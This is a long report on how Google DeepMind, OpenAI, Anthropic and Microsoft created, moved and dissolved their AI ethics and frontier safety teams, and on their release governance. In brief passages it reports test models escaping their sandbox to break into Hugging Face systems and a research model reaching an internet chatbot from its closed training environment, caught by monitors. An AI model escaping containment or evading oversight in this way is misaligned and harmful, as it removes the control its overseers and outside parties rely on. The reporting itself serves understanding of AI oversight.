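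WIRED broke the news of the split in January 2024. Gennai and Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist, had just left, Tangdall for the software company Salesforce. According to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, 10% of the team stayed in Responsible Innovation and 90% moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services. In a team of 30, that is about three people staying and 27 moving. BTW Media adds that there were no reports of layoffs and that Google had several hundred other employees working on AI oversight.

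Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the change would strengthen responsible innovation and extend it across the company, but he declined to say who would manage the reviews. Without that information, the change is hard to classify. It was a transfer if the 27 people kept doing their reviews, but closer to a dispersal if trust and safety assigned them to spam and fraud, even though they moved together.

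BTW Media reports that the compliance office belonged to Google's global affairs division, and Digital Watch places trust and safety in the same division. Gennai had led user research in trust and safety before she founded her team. So the reviewers probably kept the same divisional leadership when they moved, but lost their director, their best-known ethicist and perhaps their task.

### Closer to the models

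In April 2024 Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that Google was moving the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The move reunited them with model builders from whom Google's 2023 merger had separated them. Pichai was also moving Research's remaining model-building teams to DeepMind, so any responsible-AI researchers who stayed would have been studying models built entirely elsewhere. He confirmed that "other responsibility teams" had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in AI testing. He expected the changes to clarify accountability and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users.

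Two months earlier, in February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced racially diverse images of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. A specialist working closely with the engineers during tuning might have caught the fault. Pichai did not mention the episode in his note, so any influence it had on the transfer is conjecture.

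Pichai presented all the changes as a way to "improve velocity and execution". That aim may help a risk team, because a finding is more useful if it reaches the right engineer in a day rather than a month. It may also put the team under the builders' deadlines. Pichai didn't name the teams he was moving, give a headcount or say whether those teams could delay a release.

### DeepMind's safety organisation and its councils

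DeepMind had reorganised its own safety work shortly before the responsible-AI teams arrived. In February 2024 it formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment under Anca Dragan, a specialist in human-robot interaction from the University of California, Berkeley. Its leaders described the structure that August. One team worked on alignment and the most severe risks, and its work included dangerous-capability evaluations. They said the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. A second team, Gemini Safety, trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. A third, Voices of All in Alignment, studied how a model should treat people whose values and opinions differ.

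DeepMind's safety organisation has a wider remit than the term "frontier safety team" implies. At launch, its near-term aims included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and avoiding the amplification of bias, all of which concern people who use the models now. From spring 2024, DeepMind therefore had both former Google Research staff working on responsible AI and a safety organisation that dealt with some of the same harms.

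Two internal councils oversaw this work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the company's Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding review group. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chaired it. The council assessed DeepMind's research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advised the teams responsible for that work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), led the AGI Safety Council. It dealt with the extreme risks that might come from AGI, which usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

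Google DeepMind (2025) stated in December, when it announced a partnership with the British government's AI Security Institute, that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed both ethics and safety assessments. The councils therefore did not divide neatly into one for ethics and one for safety. Legg's council had the narrower job of analysing AGI risk and recommending safety measures, as Google DeepMind (2025) had explained in April. The councils seem to have differed mainly in the severity of the harms they covered, with the broader one considering every kind of harm and Legg's concentrating on the worst.

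DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its published policy on severe risks, gave the councils formal authority beyond making recommendations in some cases. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability, an appropriate governance body must review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The framework lists both councils as examples of such a body, along with a compliance council in Google's trust and safety department. People outside DeepMind could therefore already have a formal say over its most dangerous models before Google decided to move the responsibility unit.

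### The move to global affairs

DeepMind's leadership changed first. On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced to employees that Demis Hassabis was giving up the daily running of the laboratory, which he had co-founded. He became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and now reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis wrote of strong momentum and did not mention the responsibility unit. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gave a much bleaker account of the laboratory.

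Three weeks later, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was moving the unit of about 90 people into global affairs. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the decision, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), a trade newsletter's summary of her article. The unit tests whether Google's models could help with CBRN weapons and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

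Staff told their managers that the transfer would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a related worry, that the unit would become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists the same concerns about access, independence and threat detection. These accounts appear to rest on the Journal's reporting, so they add little evidence of their own. They also omit how many of the 90 people objected.

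Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. The teams' history gives this claim some support. Since early 2024, most of the former Responsible Innovation staff had worked in trust and safety, inside global affairs, while the responsible-AI researchers had gone to DeepMind. If trust and safety is still in global affairs, the 2026 decision puts the two groups in one department for the first time. It would unite them more fully if the 90 people include the researchers who arrived in April 2024, but Google has not said whether they do.

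In Drecksler's summary, Google does not answer the staff's point about access. Two years earlier, Pichai had moved responsible-AI teams into DeepMind to improve their work by putting them closer to the models. Unless the way teams obtain models and information has since changed, the same reasoning counts against moving such a unit out. Only the people who build an unreleased model can supply it without its safeguards for a CBRN test. Outside DeepMind, the unit will need an agreement that guarantees it early versions and enough time to test them. Google may have made such an agreement, but it does not mention one in its reported reply.

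The complaint about independence is more debatable. A department that lobbies legislators has an interest in presenting Google's models as safe, and an alarming test result would make its work harder. But DeepMind's leaders are responsible for releasing Gemini models on time, so the unit was under pressure there too. OpenAI, by contrast, has moved safety staff closer to its researchers, which suggests that companies have not agreed on where these teams belong.

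These accounts do not name the research groups that were to stay. The AI Safety and Alignment organisation is the most likely candidate, since it consists largely of researchers and nobody reported it leaving. Kavukcuoglu's responsibility for frontier research is consistent with that, though Pichai did not mention safety research when he described the job. It is also unclear whether the transfer took place. DIGITIMES dates the wider reorganisation to early September, but the reports are from late August, when the move was still a plan.

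### A unit that did both kinds of work

DeepMind's responsibility unit does both CBRN testing, which is typical frontier safety work, and research on chatbots' effects on their users, which is typical responsible-AI work. Google then decided to move the two together.

Being in the global affairs department may affect weapons-risk testing and research on users' wellbeing differently. People who test models for weapons risks need access to unreleased models and to specialists who understand them. Wellbeing researchers need conversations and surveys collected after release, and they may benefit from working near trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse of Google's services. But they also need the model builders' help when fixing a problem requires retraining a model, as it may for sycophancy.

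The career of Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, shows how closely the two fields can connect. *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces his work in both. In a 2020 paper, he argued that alignment is a political problem as well as a technical one, because somebody must choose which values to build into a machine. He opposed imposing a single moral system because people in a free society reasonably disagree about values. In 2021, his team warned that language models could spread bias and falsehoods, damage the environment, undermine copyright and lead users to trust a machine as if it were a person.

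Gabriel later applied the same approach to sycophancy. He argued that a system that learns from people's approval will learn that agreeing with them is the easiest way to get it. Huxiu reports that the work influenced how Google trained Gemini. It also reports that DeepMind internally uses a framework from Gabriel's team that treats alignment as a relationship among the AI system, its user, its developer and society. The framework gives engineers a way to describe the conflict that arises when a developer who profits from long conversations wants a more flattering model than is good for the user.

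The August 2026 decision still divided DeepMind's work, but differently from the usual split between ethics and safety. As far as the reports show, Google decided to move a unit that tests models and studies their effects, and to keep research groups in the laboratory. Both the unit and the research groups probably include people who work on severe risks. The Frontier Safety staff in Dragan's organisation were running dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024, and the responsibility unit was running the CBRN tests in 2026. Google may have reassigned the tests between those dates, or each group may have covered different dangers.

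The move is hard to count as a loss for either responsible AI or frontier safety. DIGITIMES calls the unit an "AI safety team" in its headline and an AI "responsibility team" in its opening sentence. A reader might conclude that Google was downgrading its work on catastrophic risk if they saw only the headline, or its work on ethics if they saw only the opening sentence.

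## Creating and dissolving frontier safety units: OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Teams that work on catastrophic risk have lasted no longer than ethics teams. Since 2023 OpenAI has had four units that prepared in different ways for very capable AI. It had closed three by February 2026, and it disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded the fourth in July 2026.

| Unit | Task | Leaders | Size | Start and end | What happened to its people |
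|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | No firm figure | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders and several researchers left, while others joined other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | No firm figure | Start unclear, ended October 2024 | Brundage left and OpenAI reassigned the rest |
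| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | Seven | September 2024 to early 2026 | Achiam became "chief futurist" and the staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards against severe harm | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | No firm figure | October 2023, end disputed | Senior staff took over the work by subject, and Scandinaro got a new role |

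### Three teams for three time horizons

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, left in July 2023. By the end of that year the company had divided its safety work among three teams, according to how far off each danger seemed. Safety Systems, under Lilian Weng, dealt with the models people were already using, Preparedness with the more capable models that would come next, and Superalignment with future machines more intelligent than any person.

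Safety Systems therefore handled most harm to current users, while the other two teams worked on severe risks. However, Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that researchers working on the dangers of AGI also devised some of the best methods for keeping today's chatbots from using racist language or writing malware. By February 2025, OpenAI also had "platform safety" teams. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) explained that these teams write the rules for using its products, watch for abuse, act against offenders and pass what they learn to the other safety teams.

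### Superalignment and its computing power

Superalignment was the best known of the four units, largely because of how much computing power OpenAI promised it. When OpenAI announced the team, it said it would commit 20% of its computing power to the effort over four years, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. Training and testing large models takes a lot of computing power, so a safety team without it can do little experimental work.

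OpenAI's original announcement was narrower than that summary. It promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount. OpenAI was buying much more, so the team's share of the total was bound to shrink. If capacity quadrupled, for example, the promised amount would be 5% of the new total.

Fortune later reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to a 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing resources. Those struggles gave the team good reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep its promise, although OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, since the promise covered four years and the team lasted only ten months.

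Leike and Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, both announced their departures in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and wanted much more of the company's effort to go into security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more to do. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, then posted a statement from himself and Altman, in which they argued that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities so that the world could prepare. In CNBC's account, neither reply addressed computing power.

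Alignment research at OpenAI continued after the team closed. By the end of that month John Schulman, also a co-founder, was head of alignment science, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). He left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. Sutskever had by then founded his own company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and said that those who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He also said that there was a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they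 could publish.

A spokesperson answered that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson did not dispute the count or offer another. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues to learn of later departures. His count covers people in several teams but leaves out those who worked on the safety of current models, whose number may have been growing. He acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

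Resignations also played a larger part in the losses he counts than in the closures at Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI did not dismiss these researchers, and the ones Goldman names resigned over several months. A company can lose a team's knowledge this way without deciding to cut anything, though its decisions about computing power and publication may drive people out.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

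OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, after the team's leader resigned. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI Readiness, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI would reassign his team. The team had advised the company on its own capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness for it.

CNBC and Obsolete both quoted Brundage's warning that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. He thought the rest of the world was unprepared too. In the same post, he wrote that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company and the world were ready now was a separate question from whether they were on course to be ready in time. His reasons for leaving included a wish to be less biased, a belief that his research would have more effect outside the company, and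 limits on what he could publish. OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported his decision and was grateful for his work.

Brundage's complaint about publishing is the part that most resembles Kokotajlo's criticism, and OpenAI's reply did not address it. Otherwise his departure was friendlier than Leike's. OpenAI dispersed his team rather than find it a new leader, which shows how much a small advisory unit can depend on one person.

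Mission Alignment began a month before AGI Readiness ended. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Altman named Joshua Achiam as its leader on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI transferred its seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. He had left the company by August.

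The unit's name has caused some confusion. Gizmodo wrote that the unit seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, and TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the successor. Platformer's description suggests, however, that the unit's work had more to do with the company's purpose than with research on controlling models. OpenAI probably lost little technical capacity by closing it. If it lost anything, it was a few people whose job was to remind their colleagues of the company's purpose.

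### Preparedness and its three heads

The Preparedness team came closest to the definition of a frontier safety team. OpenAI announced it in October 2023. The company's framework that December formally established the team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The framework set out how OpenAI would test models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and CBRN weapons, and limited what the company could do with models that scored too high.

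None of the team's heads held the job for a full year. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. The company told CNBC that he would still work on AI safety. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all", but one anonymous opinion is weak evidence about a whole company.

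His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had earlier built Meta's Responsible AI team, so people do move between the two kinds of work. In spring 2025 he left the post to become what he called an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, because he wanted to write code again after years in management. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in revising the Preparedness Framework and would probably keep some role in that work.

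The same spokesperson also said that OpenAI had recently put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that the preparedness work was "now distributed across multiple teams" covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. So OpenAI was already describing the work as dispersed in April 2025, more than a year before anyone reported the end of the team.

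OpenAI kept the Preparedness name, however. In December 2025 Altman publicly advertised for a new head of Preparedness, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job, which he held for about five months.

### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. WIRED, which saw the memo, also reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams there, took over his role on an interim basis, under Glaese.

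Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and taken over from Weng in 2024. His work covered current models, alignment and dangerous-capability evaluations. By then the teams were less clearly divided by time horizon than in 2023, because one executive was responsible for both near-term and long-term dangers.

Chen attributed the change partly to rising demands on safety staff, because OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them faster. He also wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to TNW, critics responded that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. By TNW's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

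It is unclear whether the reorganisation led Heidecke to leave. WIRED placed his departure after it, while the opening sentence of TNW's article and the line under its headline give opposite orders. Chen thanked him in the memo. Neither outlet quotes Heidecke as saying he left because of the reorganisation, though a manager might well resign when he finds a new layer of management above him.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

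The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Several outlets repeated the story, including TNW in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which later added OpenAI's denial at the top. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

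The two sides agree on much of the arrangement. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI likewise said that each area has its own leader. Neither side claims the company stopped the work, and TNW found no sign of job losses. Scandinaro stayed and now works on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. That fits OpenAI's list of areas, though its statement does not name him.

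They disagree about whether these people still form a team. The reported arrangement looks like a dispersal if a team needs its own head who sees all the severe risks together, but OpenAI can fairly say that Preparedness still exists if it is enough for specialists to share a task and answer to the same executive. The company had already used the name in this looser sense in its April 2025 statement. OpenAI has not said whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all of the Preparedness work and nothing else, and at the time of TNW's article it had not named the leaders for each area.

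OpenAI's explanation of the wider restructuring is also consistent with both readings. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW adds a commercial motive, reporting that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Altman had told staff to cut "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Altman may not have meant safety work, and TNW does not say whether it counts as a side quest.

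The timing made the report more alarming. In early July, OpenAI discovered that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

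TNW observes that the pause came in August, after the team most associated with such restraint had gone, but concedes that the sequence does not prove a connection. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI was still acting on catastrophic risk, since some part of the company could still halt a valuable project. It is much weaker evidence that the new arrangement works as well as the old one. The tests that raised concerns may have begun while Preparedness still had its own head, and pausing after a break-in at another company was an easier decision than most.

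Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety for the sake of shiny products, in almost the same words he had used two years earlier. He knows the company well, but he now works for Anthropic, its closest rival.

Counts of the safety units OpenAI has closed vary depending on whether they include Mission Alignment and Preparedness. TNW's August article calls Preparedness the third, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Its July article had already listed three because it included Mission Alignment. A reader who leaves out Mission Alignment and accepts OpenAI's denial about Preparedness would count two.

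### Ethics staff and users in crisis

OpenAI's ethics staff went through the same turnover. In August 2025 the company appointed Chloé Bakalar, formerly chief ethicist at Meta, as head of ethics. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reported her exit on 11 August 2026, citing the Financial Times. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* says she had been there for less than a year and lists her alongside Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal. Within a few weeks, the company had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and the former chair of its Safety Advisory Group.

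Business Insider, as cited by TNW, counted twelve executives who had left by mid-August, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One person told Axios that insiders saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, while Brockman publicly presented them as a change of corporate focus. With so many executives leaving, the loss of one head of ethics is weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks of ethics. Whether the company fills the post again will be better evidence.

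Much of the practical work on harm to current users belonged to a less visible group, the model policy team, which helped decide how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, including those who talked about suicide or showed signs of psychosis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It said it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and that, by its own measurements, an update to GPT-5 had cut unwanted answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%.

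WIRED reported the following month that the team's leader, Andrea Vallone, would leave at the end of the year and that her staff would report to Heidecke in the meantime. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team, which Leike leads. Her move is another example of the overlap between work on users' wellbeing and work on alignment.

For a time, Heidecke was responsible for both the dangerous-capability evaluations and the staff whose work concerned users in crisis. If the model policy team was still under him in July 2026, Chen's reorganisation moved both kinds of work under Glaese. These reporting lines make it hard to describe OpenAI's changes as a contest between ethics and catastrophic risk. Bakalar's place in the structure is less clear.

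### Who reviews and who decides

While the teams changed, OpenAI kept two committees above them. The Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff from several departments. The board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman among the members. That September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee, which no longer included Altman, would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

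Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends the safeguards a model needs, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders responsible for revenue therefore also decide whether to release a model. The staff most likely to understand a model's dangers can advise against releasing it but cannot block the release themselves.

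In November 2026 OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, and it says it held back several models for this reason, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

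The most detailed news account of the paper, 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions made at each stage and that the board committee oversees them. This is weaker than requiring the group to approve every step. Neither news account names the team that carries out the safety review or the person who makes the final decision. The 2025 framework gives that decision to company leaders, and OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, so they probably still make it.

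Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident to the public, and if colleagues disagree, the advisory group makes the final decision. This lets safety staff decide what is disclosed after an incident, but not whether a model is released. It also partly addresses Brundage's and Kokotajlo's complaints about publishing, provided that the group is willing to embarrass the company. The group's chair changes yearly, and Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, has left.

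Software now makes some of the decisions to stop a model that people used to make. On 20 September 2026 a research model found a way to send questions from its closed training environment to a chatbot on the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Under the rules in the November paper, a monitor that detects a research model on the internet alerts security staff and halts the job automatically, so who has the authority to stop a model matters less for this one danger. Most of the judgments that Preparedness used to make, such as how much a model would help someone build a weapon, cannot be reduced to such a rule.

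OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, which is a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine this work. In November 2026 it announced that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors" inside the company. Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees,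 and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to employees would be especially useful at OpenAI, where even a former employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety or who was working on it.

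## Other arrangements: Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI

Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft keeps responsible-AI and frontier safety work fully apart. Anthropic has put the researchers who test its models for dangerous capabilities in the same institute as those who study AI's effects on society, while its alignment researchers work elsewhere. Microsoft handles bias and weapons risk in one company-wide programme but applies different rules to each. xAI develops the Grok chatbot and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. It is harder to classify because the evidence about its safety work comes largely from a former engineer who is suing it.

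### Anthropic's institute and its scaling officer

Anthropic describes what each of its research teams does. Alignment studies the risks of AI models and how to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Interpretability tries to understand how models work internally. The Frontier Red Team examines what the newest models mean for computer security, biological security and autonomous systems. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in the real world.

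In March 2026 Anthropic combined its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts team and economists in a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder. The institute has about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. In May, Anthropic (2026) gave it four subjects: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI's role in AI research. Social scientists and specialists in biological weapons therefore now have the same chief. Anthropic did not move its Alignment and Interpretability teams into the institute.

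The institute's place in the company is less certain. In a 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic placed the Frontier Red Team within its Policy organisation. The advertisement may be older than the institute, since Anthropic described Public Policy as a separate organisation, under Sarah Heck, when it launched the institute. If the advertisement is still correct, Anthropic has put weapons-risk researchers in the part of the company that deals with governments, much as Google decided to do with DeepMind's responsibility unit.

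It is harder to tell which team is responsible for discrimination, because Anthropic doesn't mention it in any of its one-sentence team descriptions. Societal Impacts researchers published a study in 2023 of whether Claude discriminated in decisions such as loan approvals, and Anthropic now reports its bias tests in the safeguards chapter of its system cards. Societal Impacts and Safeguards may share the work, but Anthropic doesn't say in its descriptions who is responsible for the result.

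Anthropic has an officer responsible for catastrophic risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, requires the company to maintain a Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures the work has enough resources and settles questions of interpretation. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive approve the report and have the final say on whether its assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

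The officer and chief executive have limited authority. They must send each approved report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. If Anthropic wants to release a risky model mainly because its rivals already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The officer and chief executive can propose changes to the policy, but only the board can adopt them. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) also let the trust request an outside review of a report.

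The policy's governance rules do not cover a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, so it is unclear whether the officer could stop a release alone. That may depend on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took it over in October 2024, and the current policy does not name the holder. A co-founder is harder to overrule than an ordinary manager but also has a large financial interest in the company's releases.

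The officer's powers under the policy do not cover ordinary discrimination. Anthropic addresses non-catastrophic harms through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and through its research on societal impacts.

### Microsoft's single programme

The Office of Responsible AI, which survived the 2023 layoffs, is at the centre of Microsoft's programme. Natasha Crampton, its first head, is now the company's chief responsible AI officer. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the office works with product teams on sensitive uses of AI and gives early advice on new capabilities that existing rules don't cover. The AI Red Team, which Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded in 2018, attacks Microsoft's systems to find their weaknesses. It carried out more than 100 of these operations in 2025.

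Microsoft has a separate Frontier Governance Framework that sets extra tests for the most capable models. Over the past year the company rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for all its AI work, so that a team following the rules for frontier models also meets the framework's requirements. A council of corporate vice presidents, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the programme.

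Some Microsoft staff work on both kinds of risk. The University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) profiles Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice. Ballard trained in value-sensitive design, a method of building human values into technology from the start, and now also deals with "frontier risks" such as biological weapons and cyberwarfare. She is only one director, but her career suggests that the two kinds of work don't need different people.

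The rewritten Standard also covers a harm that fits neither kind of team well. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires developers to stop chatbots from presenting themselves as human-like and to set limits that keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with them, with stronger protection for young people. The policy would probably cover cases where a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

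The people building Microsoft's models are writing some of their own alignment rules, rather than taking them all from the central programme. In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, published a 37-page draft code on alignment and human control of superintelligence. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the division intends to use the code for models it develops in 2027 and later.

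### An imagined release

Suppose Microsoft trains a large general-purpose model. It plans to offer the model to other businesses through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and to use it in its own tool for ranking job applicants. The model and its test results are invented, but the steps follow the transparency report and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

The developers first answer a short set of factual questions, and software sends them the requirements that apply. This model falls under laws such as the EU AI Act, so they receive the rules for frontier models as well as the core rules for every model.

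Microsoft starts testing during training, measuring six general skills, including scientific reasoning and advanced software engineering, at four points between the main stage of training and release. These tests serve as an early warning, on the assumption that a model with poor scientific reasoning is unlikely to help anyone design a weapon. To keep the tests informative, Microsoft uses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. The imagined model's scientific reasoning improves sharply, so it goes on to a deeper assessment.

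Testers now try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools or training it further on the task. Internal experts who are independent of the developers decide whether to involve outside specialists. The testers find that the model gives someone with a science degree meaningful help in making and delivering a known biological weapon. Microsoft rates that as "high", the third of its four levels. That level closely resembles CB-1, where Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1.

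Microsoft's internal benchmarking platform includes tests of biology skills and of how fairly a model represents people. Its tests reveal another fault in the imagined model, which writes weaker assessments of job applicants with women's names.

For the weapons result, Microsoft must add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and restricting access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It then tests the model again. If it cannot bring the rating down to "medium" or "low", it must pause development and release. The framework has no rating or automatic pause for the biased assessments. Microsoft's wider programme requires the developers to reduce the model's overall risk to "an appropriate level". Any remaining bias goes into the documentation, so that companies building on the model can test for it and correct it.

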